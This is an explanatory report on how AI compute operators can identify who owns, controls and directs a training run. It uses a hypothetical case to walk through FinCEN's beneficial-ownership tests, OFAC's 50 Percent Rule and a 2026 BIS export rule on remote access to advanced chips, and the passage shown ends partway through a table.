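# Finding out who is behind an AI training run: beneficial ownership rules and the OFAC 50 Percent Rule

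## The customer, the owner and the developer behind a training run

An AI training run is a long computation that fits a model's parameters to data. Some developers own the specialised chips that a large run needs, but many rent them from a compute operator (a cloud provider or data-centre company). The operator knows who signed the contract but may know little about who is building the model. This gap matters legally as well as practically because the United States restricts which companies may use its most advanced chips. Banks and exporters have long faced a similar problem. To find out who is behind a company, they ask who owns it, search company registries and compare names with sanctions lists. Regulators now expect compute operators to do much the same.

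### Six parties to one run

Suppose a company named Alder Ltd rents 4,000 chips for ten weeks. Alder is the customer of record, the legal entity that signs the contract. Two sisters named Birch each own half of its shares. They take no part in running the business, because a man named Castell lent Alder its starting capital on terms that let him appoint and dismiss its directors. A trading firm, Dunmore, pays the invoices. Engineers from Elm, a contract engineering firm, log in, load the data, and start and stop the job. When the run ends, Elm hands the finished model to Fenwick, a laboratory in another country that commissioned the work and wrote the specification.

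The case is imaginary, and nothing in it is unlawful in itself. Most runs are simpler because a laboratory signs the contract, pays and does its own engineering. The real developer is the organisation that directs a training run and receives the resulting model, whoever signed the contract. Usually one organisation does both, but here Elm directs the daily work, while Fenwick decided what Elm should build and keeps the model. Fenwick is therefore better described as the real developer, though a careful operator would want to know about both.

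### Owning a company and controlling it

The Birch sisters are Alder's legal owners because their names are on the share register. A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. By that test, Alder's beneficial owners are the two sisters and Castell, who owns none of the company.

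Castell's position is fairly common. Control is power over a company's decisions, and it usually comes from shares. It can also come from a contract, such as the one that gives Castell the right to choose directors, from a class of shares with extra votes, or from a loan that the lender may convert into voting stock. MemberCheck's *Preventing Misuse of Legal Persons* lists this kind of loan as a source of control in its summary of international guidance.

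The Central Bank of Nigeria tells financial institutions to look first for people who control a company through ownership and then for people who control it by other means, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory Update CBN Guidance on Ultimate Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons*. A checker who stopped after the first step would record the Birch sisters and miss Castell. The bank also warns that a person who acts for a company does not necessarily control it, so the manager who signed may not control the company, even if the operator has met no one else.

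Some rules concern owners that are companies instead of people. If another company held Alder's shares, and a third company held that company's shares, the company at the top of the chain would be Alder's ultimate parent. US export rules on chips often depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Several ordinary arrangements can separate the customer of record from the people behind it. One is the shell company, which has no significant business or staff of its own. Founders use shells to hold a patent or a building, or to separate one venture's debts from another's. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint report by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, also describes shelf companies, which their founders register and then leave dormant for a long time.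 An early incorporation date is therefore weak evidence that a customer has been operating for long.

A front company presents itself as independent while acting for someone hidden, and it may have real staff and business. The joint report ties the term to illicit finance, but people also have lawful reasons to buy through a front. Walt Disney's company bought the land for its Florida resort in the 1960s through companies with unrelated names, so that sellers would not raise their prices.

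A nominee holds shares or an office in their own name on another's instructions, as brokers routinely do for ordinary investors. International standards require nominees to tell the company whom they act for, according to NameScan's *What is a Beneficial Owner?*. A compute operator still has to ask the company to find out. An intermediary is a reseller, broker or service firm that stands between the compute operator and the user of the compute, and it may simply offer local billing and technical support. FATF noted when it published the joint report that corporate vehicles are important to commerce. Finding one of these arrangements is a reason to ask more questions, but seldom enough reason to refuse a customer.

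### Why the operator is a possible checkpoint

A large run is hard to carry out unnoticed. An operator can estimate its size with a formula that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out for audits of cloud customers:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, worked through a training run of 10²⁶ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP), the reporting threshold at the time under a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (also called an accelerator), has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, meaning 40 percent of peak speed, finishing the run in 60 days (5.2 million seconds) takes about 48,000 H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, the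 run costs at least $350 million. If Alder's 4,000 chips were H100s at the same utilization, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks, a tenth of that run's total.

Those figures date from 2023, and the same work would take fewer of the newer chips, but a customer would still have to arrange such a large purchase with the provider. Heim and Egan reported that customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate, and that providers often built clusters for particular customers' needs. The operator can therefore ask questions before signing a contract.

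*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) added reasons that have less to do with scarcity. Large runs need many chips in one place with fast links between them, and few companies can supply that. Operators already keep usage records for billing. They can also cut off a customer halfway through a run, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. The argument is weakest where a developer runs its own data centre, because no independent operator controls the developer's access to the chips.

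### What different operators can see

How much an operator can find out depends on what it sells. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) separates the hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) from smaller providers such as CoreWeave. A data-centre landlord leases out space, power and cooling, and its tenant brings the servers, so the tenant is, strictly speaking, the compute operator. A reseller buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on.

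| Operator | What it knows about the customer | What it can measure | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale cloud | Contract, payments, logins, often years of other dealings | Chip-hours, network traffic, power, often chip utilization | Code and data; users behind a reseller |
| Smaller GPU cloud | Contract, payments, logins | The same kinds of data, in detail that varies by firm | Code and data; users behind a reseller |
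| Data-centre landlord | The tenant's lease and payments | Power draw | The tenant's own customers and their jobs |
| Reseller | Its buyer's identity, payments and stated purpose | Usage totals from the cloud above it | The machines themselves |

An operator's records of how much computing a customer used are more reliable than its records of who the customer is. Heim, Fist and colleagues found that customers can fake much of the identifying information, such as names, billing addresses and the internet addresses they log in from. Chip-hours are very hard to fake, because the operator meters its own hardware.

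Sources disagree somewhat about whether the landlord can recognise AI training from power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) holds that power draw alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Heim, Fist and colleagues cite experiments in which software classified computing jobs with high accuracy from power data alone, but they caution that researchers in this field mostly generated their own test jobs, on few kinds of hardware. A landlord would have to classify jobs it did not create, on more varied hardware, and even a correct classification would not show whose model was being trained.

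Selling through a reseller splits the records between two firms. The reseller knows who the buyer is, but the cloud provider, which has the records of the machines, lists the reseller as its customer. If Alder were a reseller and Elm its buyer, the cloud provider could have flawless records on Alder and never see Elm's name.

### Bringing the banks' duties to compute

Ownership checks developed as a way to trace illicit money. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) gives their purpose as stopping criminals, the corrupt and sanctions evaders from using anonymous companies to hide dirty money. OFAC, the US sanctions office, applies a similar idea in its 50 Percent Rule, which extends a freeze on sanctioned persons' property to companies in which they hold half or more, alone or together. For these purposes, ownership is close to what the checker wants to know, because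 a money launderer has to keep some claim on the money to benefit from it, and a patient search for that claim can lead to the launderer.

A developer does not need an ownership stake in the customer. Fenwick has none in Alder, and a service contract still gives it the computing time and finished model it wants. If Alder answers every ownership question truthfully, the operator gets the names of three people, none of whom is developing a model. The open question about ownership checks on compute is whether tools for finding the holder of property can also find the developer of a model. This matters in practice in cases such as that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose links to China drew a US investigation.

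Egan and Heim made the most detailed early case for having cloud providers identify large users, so that the government could restrict particular ones. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its export regulations didn't cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). US cloud providers also had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access because they thought it would take business from American providers and push China towards its own hardware.

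Their proposal was based on the know-your-customer (KYC) duty of banks, which must identify clients and their beneficial owners, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicions. For compute providers, the duty would begin at a threshold of total operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time. The government would review the threshold regularly. Providers would track accumulated chip-hours, issue warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that crossed it without passing the checks.

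Providers would check proof of incorporation, directors, senior managers and all beneficial owners against government registries. They would also ask what the computing was for, look into subletting where relevant, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Signs of high risk included being on a US sanctions or export list, an unclear source of funding, and logins or large data flows that pointed to a country of concern. Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to require providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on its Entity List of restricted parties.

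Egan and Heim expected the cost of checking customers to be bearable because the checks would cover only the handful of developers who could spend $50 million on a training run. Banks have to check every customer, and financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim also took warnings from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Once banks began reporting, customers started to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 limit, and a developer could split a training project in the same way.

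Privacy is the objection that bears most directly on ownership. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other regulation, including privacy law. Heim, Fist and colleagues answer that laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. That answer works less well for beneficial owners than for chip-hours, because beneficial owners are individuals by definition, and Egan and Heim's list includes their home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers.

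The proposal also relied on a FinCEN rule, due in January 2024, that required companies to report their beneficial owners. Egan and Heim hoped the rule would make shell companies less useful for evasion, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

Parts of the scheme have nevertheless reached US export law. A January BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) made rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition for certain chip exports. BIS's November 2026 remote access rule extends to customers that train models for companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

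Egan and Heim's list would do fairly well on the Alder case, though mostly through questions unrelated to shares. Incorporation papers confirm Alder's identity, and honest answers about ownership and control identify the sisters and Castell. The question about funding leads to Dunmore, and login addresses may lead to Elm. The operator depends largely on what Alder chooses to say about the purpose of the run to find Fenwick. The only other trace on the list is a large flow of data abroad, but a finished model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each is one terabyte, which could easily pass for routine traffic from a customer of this size.

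## Deciding which customers and workloads must be checked

A large cloud provider cannot question every customer as closely as it should question Alder, so it has to decide which customers and jobs to look into. For data centres outside the United States, part of that decision is now settled by an export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies have had to comply with this interim final rule since BIS published it on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until mid-January 2027 and BIS may still change the text.

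### What triggers a licence

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. A supplier needs a BIS licence before it ships advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for a restricted company. Aggregate TPP is the summed processing performance of the chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

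China is the most important country on that list for AI, and for US export purposes it includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Summaries of the list differ. Katten names 24 countries besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22, so an operator should take the list from the regulations themselves.

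"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier that suspects the truth and avoids asking may therefore still need a licence.

The duty continues after the chips are shipped. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence like any other covered transaction. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt lawfully imported 5,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers. If it rents 1,000 of them to a Shanghai company in 2027, it needs a licence even though no hardware moves. This applies regardless of who imported the chips, and WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

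BIS will consider applications case by case. Katten notes that an application to sell the same chips directly to a restricted company generally faces a presumption of denial, so in theory a Chinese company has a better chance of renting the chips than of buying them.

### Data centres inside the United States

Law firms describe the rule's reach differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to a data centre "in any country", which could include the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on operators at "non-U.S. data centers". BIS's own text uses "wherever located" in one sentence and refers to "overseas" or "foreign" data centres in several others.

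The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as the regulations define them. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a chip that a supplier in California delivers to a data centre in Virginia and that stays there. Within that scope, "wherever located" means that a data centre in an allied country gets no exemption. WilmerHale also reads the text as covering shipments "to any foreign country".

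A Chinese company can rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, though sanctions and older controls on military uses still apply. The position is less certain for an operator that runs American and foreign sites as one system, because the rule adds up capacity across connected sites. Such an operator would be prudent to count its capacity at both.

### Counting to 12 million

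TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre exceeds the threshold once it has 759 H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer. Nvidia's B200 performs roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough. If Alder's 4,000 chips are H100s, their combined TPP is about 63 million, more than five times the threshold.

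Only chips in the controlled categories count towards the threshold, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. The new threshold is less than half that figure, but it limits how much of a data centre's capacity can serve restricted companies, whereas the old exception limited what a recipient could import in a year.

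The threshold counts computing across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under it by spreading a customer's workloads over several of them. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Most large clouds are designed this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

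It is less clear whether an operator must add together the TPP of separate customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question open. Katten advises tracking capacity per customer group, which suggests separate totals. WilmerHale describes counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests a single total. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one sentence and "companies" in others. Until BIS clarifies, tracking the combined total is safer.

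Smaller operators also need to calculate each customer's share of a data centre's compute. An older control, section 744.23, covers chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now interprets that phrase to include exports where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data centre's total compute. If an operator rents 300 of its 500 H100s to a Chinese company, the rented chips total 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold of 12 million, but the customer has 60 percent of the capacity. An operator that checks only the TPP threshold would miss this.

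### What a hardware threshold catches

Most laws about large AI models count the total operations in a training run. The November rule counts the chips a customer can use, whatever the customer does with them and for however long. The two can be compared by assuming a utilisation and a duration. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), 758 H100s perform:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

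| Total operations | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed with 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ | The calculation above | 758 | 90 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | About 3,250 | Nearly 13 months |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law; the revoked US executive order | About 32,500 | More than 10 years |

A restricted company training a model above either legal threshold within three months would far exceed the chip limit. The operator can also check the number of chips before the job starts, because it is in the contract. The total number of operations can only be estimated until the run ends, and the estimate depends on a utilisation figure that the operator may not have.

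The threshold misses smaller or slower projects. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that training V3, which it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, since Nvidia slowed only the links between chips to satisfy earlier export rules. That training would take about five months on 758 H800s. A restricted company could therefore train a model that would have been competitive two years ago without any operator needing a licence. Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes far less computing. The company could also rent from several unconnected operators and stay under the limit at each.

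The threshold also covers many workloads that have nothing to do with training. A Chinese bank that rents 1,000 H100s to detect fraud is over the limit, and so is a film studio that uses them to render animation. BIS intended at least part of this breadth, because its stated aim is to limit running advanced models as well as training them. With one exception discussed below, the type of workload does not determine whether the operator must check a customer, since even a customer that truthfully says it will train nothing may take the operator over the limit.

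### The headquarters test

The test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS adopted it in October 2023 to stop Chinese companies from obtaining controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is restricted, even if all its staff and the chips it uses are in Singapore.

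Jones Day describes a wider group that includes companies "owned or controlled by" people in the listed countries. That wording resembles the customer checks BIS expects, but the licence requirement itself refers only to where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Holland & Knight concludes more cautiously from the same passage that BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

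The Birch sisters own Alder directly, so it has no parent company. If its head office is outside the restricted countries, Alder passes the headquarters test even if Castell, who chooses its directors, lives in Shanghai. The operator should still find and record Castell's power over Alder. On Holland & Knight's reading, that power might also matter to the licence, so the operator should take legal advice before treating Alder as unrestricted.

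The test also doesn't depend on ownership percentages. A Chinese fund's 30 percent stake in a Singapore company does not by itself make that company restricted, although it gives the operator something to report. The Affiliates Rule, which uses a percentage, applies to companies owned by parties on certain US lists and is suspended through 10 January 2027. A headquarters is easier to look up than a chain of shareholdings, but also easier to move. A developer that relocates its head office from Beijing to Singapore, and has no parent left in China, appears to fall outside the test's wording even if most of its engineers stay in China.

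### Computing for somebody else

The rule covers access "to or for" a restricted company, and the word "for" matters most in finding the real developer. BIS explains, in a passage Holland & Knight quotes, that it includes remote access by an unrestricted customer that is training models for a restricted company, taking part in the training, or providing models to such a company.

If Fenwick, the laboratory that commissioned Alder's run, has its headquarters in Shanghai, the rule covers the whole arrangement, provided that the chips are abroad and the operator knows or has reason to know about Fenwick. This is true even though Alder signed the contract and Fenwick owns no part of Alder. Unlike an ownership check, the rule makes the service contract between two unrelated companies legally relevant, but it does not give the operator a way to discover that contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer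 expects operators to rewrite their agreements so that customers must disclose more about their own customers.

The last part of BIS's explanation could apply very broadly. Suppose a French developer rents 3,000 chips, trains a general-purpose model and licenses it to 200 businesses, one of them Chinese. The developer is "providing" a model to a restricted company, but that company did not commission the run and may account for a tiny share of the revenue. BIS's explanation gives no minimum share and no way to work out how much of the 3,000 chips' capacity would count as being "for" that buyer. Contract training is a much clearer case, and an operator with limited time should look for it first.

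A practical questionnaire would ask who will receive the model, who wrote its specification and whether anyone else is paying for the run. These questions apply to resellers too, because National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) interprets the control as covering computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary. So an operator that sells 2,000 chips' worth of capacity to a reseller needs to know about the reseller's large users.

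### The records that chip suppliers must collect

BIS has little direct contact with data centres abroad, so it relies on their need to buy chips. A supplier must obtain, and be able to produce, "sufficient information" about how the foreign data centre it sells to checks its customers. This includes whether restricted-country persons directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. Under this wording, the supplier needs an account of the checks and their results, which may be less than a full customer list.

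If the data centre operator refuses to answer or doesn't know, BIS treats this as a red flag, which obliges the supplier to inquire further. If the supplier ships without resolving it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. An operator with no restricted customers could therefore lose a delivery because it never asked who owned its customers.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also notify the recipient about the rule. According to Legal 500, the notice must explain that computing above the threshold for restricted companies needs BIS's authorisation, and that the party that changes the use must obtain it and follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The supplier must keep a record of the notice. An operator that has received one would find it hard to claim that it had not heard of the rule.

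This method probably works best on operators that are still expanding. A supplier such as Nvidia can refuse the next order from an operator that keeps poor records, but it has less influence over one that finished buying in 2025. The supplier also receives the operator's own account of its checks and has few ways to test whether a customer lied to the operator.

### Sorting the customer list

An operator can't apply the threshold to restricted customers until it knows which customers are restricted. It therefore makes sense to ask everyone who rents controlled chips a few easy questions, and to save the harder ones for a smaller group. The easy questions are where the company and its ultimate parent, if it has one, are headquartered, and whether the company is buying for anyone else.

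The operator can usually accept a plausible answer from a customer with 20 chips. It should look more closely at customers whose capacity could take it over the limit, alone or together with other restricted customers. A cut-off of 758 H100s would let through the two Chinese companies with 400 each, which together exceed it. Katten singles out large dedicated clusters, opaque resellers and brokers, and affiliates under Chinese control. It also recommends contract terms that prohibit restricted use and resale and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

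The operator also has to repeat the questions when a customer's allocation or ownership changes, because either change can create a need for a licence. A company that rented 100 chips in January may want 900 by June, and a Chinese group may buy a customer that passed every check.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that already served restricted companies before the rule appeared have a transition period. If they provide a "significant volume" of computing power and wish to continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date isn't enough.

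The provision doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably had the 12 million threshold in mind. WilmerHale also notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", so an operator that misses it mainly puts its later chip purchases at risk. Other violations of the export rules can still bring separate penalties.

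The one exception based on workload is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The supplier must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. The system must also do nothing else, so a video platform that trains a chatbot on the same chips it uses to rank clips would not qualify. According to Legal 500, the definition excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that incorporates a model that does. This probably rules out ranking systems built around language models, which may narrow the exception considerably as companies redesign their recommenders.

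Katten found a contradiction in how BIS treats these systems. The introduction to the rule lets existing operators serve them for 90 days before needing a licence, while the regulation exempts them for as long as the supplier reports. The regulation is binding and normally prevails, but an operator relying on the exemption should ask BIS to confirm it.

### The proposal for American cloud providers

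BIS had proposed a different kind of check in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers, which rent out computing, storage and networking, to identify their foreign customers and verify who they were. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, using much the same test as FinCEN's. The providers' foreign resellers would have had to run similar programmes. Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreign customers that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

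A January 2021 executive order was the legal basis for the plan's identity checks, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI was the basis for its training reports. Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS had finalized the proposal. BIS doesn't appear to have finalized it since, and Legal 500's list of the four parts of the November 2026 rule does not include it. The proposal has no legal force, but a provider may use it as a model for its own checks.

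The two schemes would identify different people in the Alder case. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have learned about the Birch sisters and Castell if Alder was a foreign company, regardless of its country or how few chips it rented. The provider would have learned about Fenwick only if the training report identified the laboratory. The November rule focuses less on shareholders and requires checking directly whom the computing is for, but it applies only above the threshold and only abroad. If Alder rents in Virginia, neither scheme currently requires the provider to ask anything.

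The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power to control foreign adversaries' access to chips through the cloud, in addition to the export of the chips themselves. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

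### Objections to the rule

The main legal objection to the rule rests partly on the stalled bill. BIS had supported the bill on what WilmerHale calls the "apparent premise" that it needed a new statute, so critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant a power it now claims to have. The rule also departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its argument depends on regulating the hardware. A government that can set conditions on a chip's export can also ask what the buyer will use it for, and export law has long included such end-use controls. The argument is fairly convincing for new shipments but weaker for a foreign operator whose chips arrived years ago, because only who sends jobs to them changes. Calling that change a transfer comes very close to regulating the service itself.

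Critics also dispute BIS's account of what its earlier rules covered. BIS maintains that the older control in section 744.23 "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips, and it encourages violators to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in the National Law Review, objects that the October 2023 rule never expressly applied the words "for an entity" to rented computing. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew partly on the belief that such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

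BIS's own earlier guidance partly supports the critics. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips or services to cloud providers for training models on behalf of Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. It would be odd for BIS to limit the warning to those uses if it already considered the larger rentals unlawful for any purpose. The guidance doesn't exclude BIS's present interpretation, but an operator that read it in 2025 could easily have concluded that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before they disclose anything.

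Nvidia objects on economic grounds. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in May 2025 that American chip controls had failed because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. The same reasoning applies to renting, since a Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Egan and Heim worried that a blanket ban would have the same effect.

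One reply is that the November rule is narrower than a ban, since small rentals are exempt from the new licence requirement and larger ones can go ahead with a licence. Supporters can add that Chinese developers already want domestic chips for security reasons, so continued access to Nvidia chips would help them train models now without necessarily keeping them as customers later. Both sides can cite the growth of data centres in Southeast Asia, which suggests that many of these developers still preferred American chips when they could rent them. How strongly the rule pushes them towards Huawei will depend on how many licences BIS grants, which operators cannot easily predict because BIS decides case by case.

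## Identifying the customer's owners and controllers

An operator that has picked out a customer for closer checking must find out who owns and runs it. American banks have followed a set procedure for this since 11 May 2018, under FinCEN's customer due diligence rule (CDD Rule, 31 CFR 1010.230). Before then, they did not have to know who owned the companies that banked with them, according to FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026).

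The rule applies to banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and certain commodities brokers. It does not apply to compute operators, and BIS's 2024 proposal to give American cloud providers a similar duty has no legal force. An operator can still copy the banks' procedure, but FinCEN designed it to detect money laundering, and some parts work poorly for checking compute customers.

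### The ownership and control tests

The regulation, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* (eCFR), contains two tests. The ownership test requires a bank to identify each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the customer's equity. The control test requires it to identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing the company, such as the chief executive or finance chief. No more than four people can each hold 25 percent, so a bank identifies between one and five people.

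Suppose five engineers found a company named Garnet Ltd, take equal shares and hire a managing director named Holt.

| Person | Share of Garnet | Ownership test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five founders | 20% | Below 25%, so not an owner | Not the manager |
| Holt, managing director | 0% | Not an owner | The bank identifies him |

The bank's file on Garnet lists only one person, a man who owns none of the company. Any three of the founders could outvote the other two and replace him. The bank has still done everything the rule requires, because FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* confirm that only the control test applies when nobody owns at least 25 percent.

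In a FinCEN example, two companies each own half of the customer. To find an individual's indirect stake, the bank multiplies the ownership percentages along each path from that person to the customer and adds the results.

| Individual | Through Company A | Through Company B | Total | Beneficial owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 60% × 50% = 30% | None | 30% | Yes |
| Betty | 40% × 50% = 20% | 33⅓% × 50% = 16⅔% | 36⅔% | Yes |
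| Carl | None | 33⅓% × 50% = 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |
| Diane | None | 33⅓% × 50% = 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |

Betty is the customer's largest owner, but neither of her stakes reaches 25 percent by itself. A checker who reviewed the two holding companies separately, without comparing the lists of names, would miss her.

At Alder, the ownership test identifies the Birch sisters, who hold half the shares each. The control test may not reveal Castell, who can dismiss every director but holds no office or shares. FinCEN expects the person named under this test to be a senior official who knows the company's daily operations, so Alder can name only its managing director. Egan and Heim's broader definition, based on substantial control, covers Castell. An operator that copies the banks' form therefore needs to add a question about who can appoint or remove the directors.

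### What the bank verifies and what it takes on trust

The bank gets its information from whoever opens the account for the company, who need not be an owner. That person gives each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number (or, for a foreigner, a passport number or similar), and certifies that the details are accurate to the best of their knowledge. FinCEN supplies an optional form for this, which the bank keeps in its own files.

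The bank then verifies the identity of each person named. It may accept a photocopy of a passport or driver's licence, contact the person, or compare the details with other sources. It may finish this work within a reasonable time after the account opens.

A bank that does all this for Betty has confirmed that she exists and that the birth date and passport number are hers, but it hasn't confirmed her 36⅔ percent stake. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* reports that FinCEN treats identity and ownership as separate matters, and the rule requires the bank to verify only identity. In FinCEN's words, a bank "need not independently investigate" the ownership structure. It may rely on what the customer declares unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call the declaration into question.

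Suppose a customer falsely declares that a retired teacher is its sole owner and sends a copy of her real passport. If the bank confirms that the passport is genuine, sees nothing odd and opens the account, it has complied with the rule even though its file names the wrong owner. FinCEN wants companies to name their real owners instead of nominees, but it makes the company responsible for doing so.

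This is a defensible compromise for banks. A large bank opens too many company accounts to examine every share register, and it can monitor the payments afterwards. A compute operator has fewer customers to examine and more at stake with each. Alder's 4,000 chips for ten weeks cost about $34 million at the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour. A lawyer could read its share register and loan agreements for a tiny fraction of that.

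The rule doesn't list the facts that should make a bank doubt a declaration. National Law Review's *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* (2026) suggests that a new signatory on an account might be a reason for doubt. Dunmore's payments could give Alder's operator a similar reason. They don't contradict what Alder said about its shareholders, but a third party that pays $34 million for another company's computing usually has some interest in that company or in the result. A bank must also record how it resolved each substantive discrepancy, and operators would do well to do the same.

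### Funds, state-owned firms, universities and listed companies

The CDD Rule covers corporations, limited liability companies, partnerships and similar foreign entities, with a long list of exclusions. Most of the excluded companies already disclose their owners to a regulator or to the public. For some other entities, the bank has to apply only the control test. These exceptions leave out much of the information a compute operator needs.

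| Customer | What the rule requires of a bank | What a compute operator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fund run by an adviser registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No beneficial owners | Who manages the fund, who its largest investors are and where they are based |
| Fund whose operator or adviser the rule does not exclude | One person who manages it | The same |
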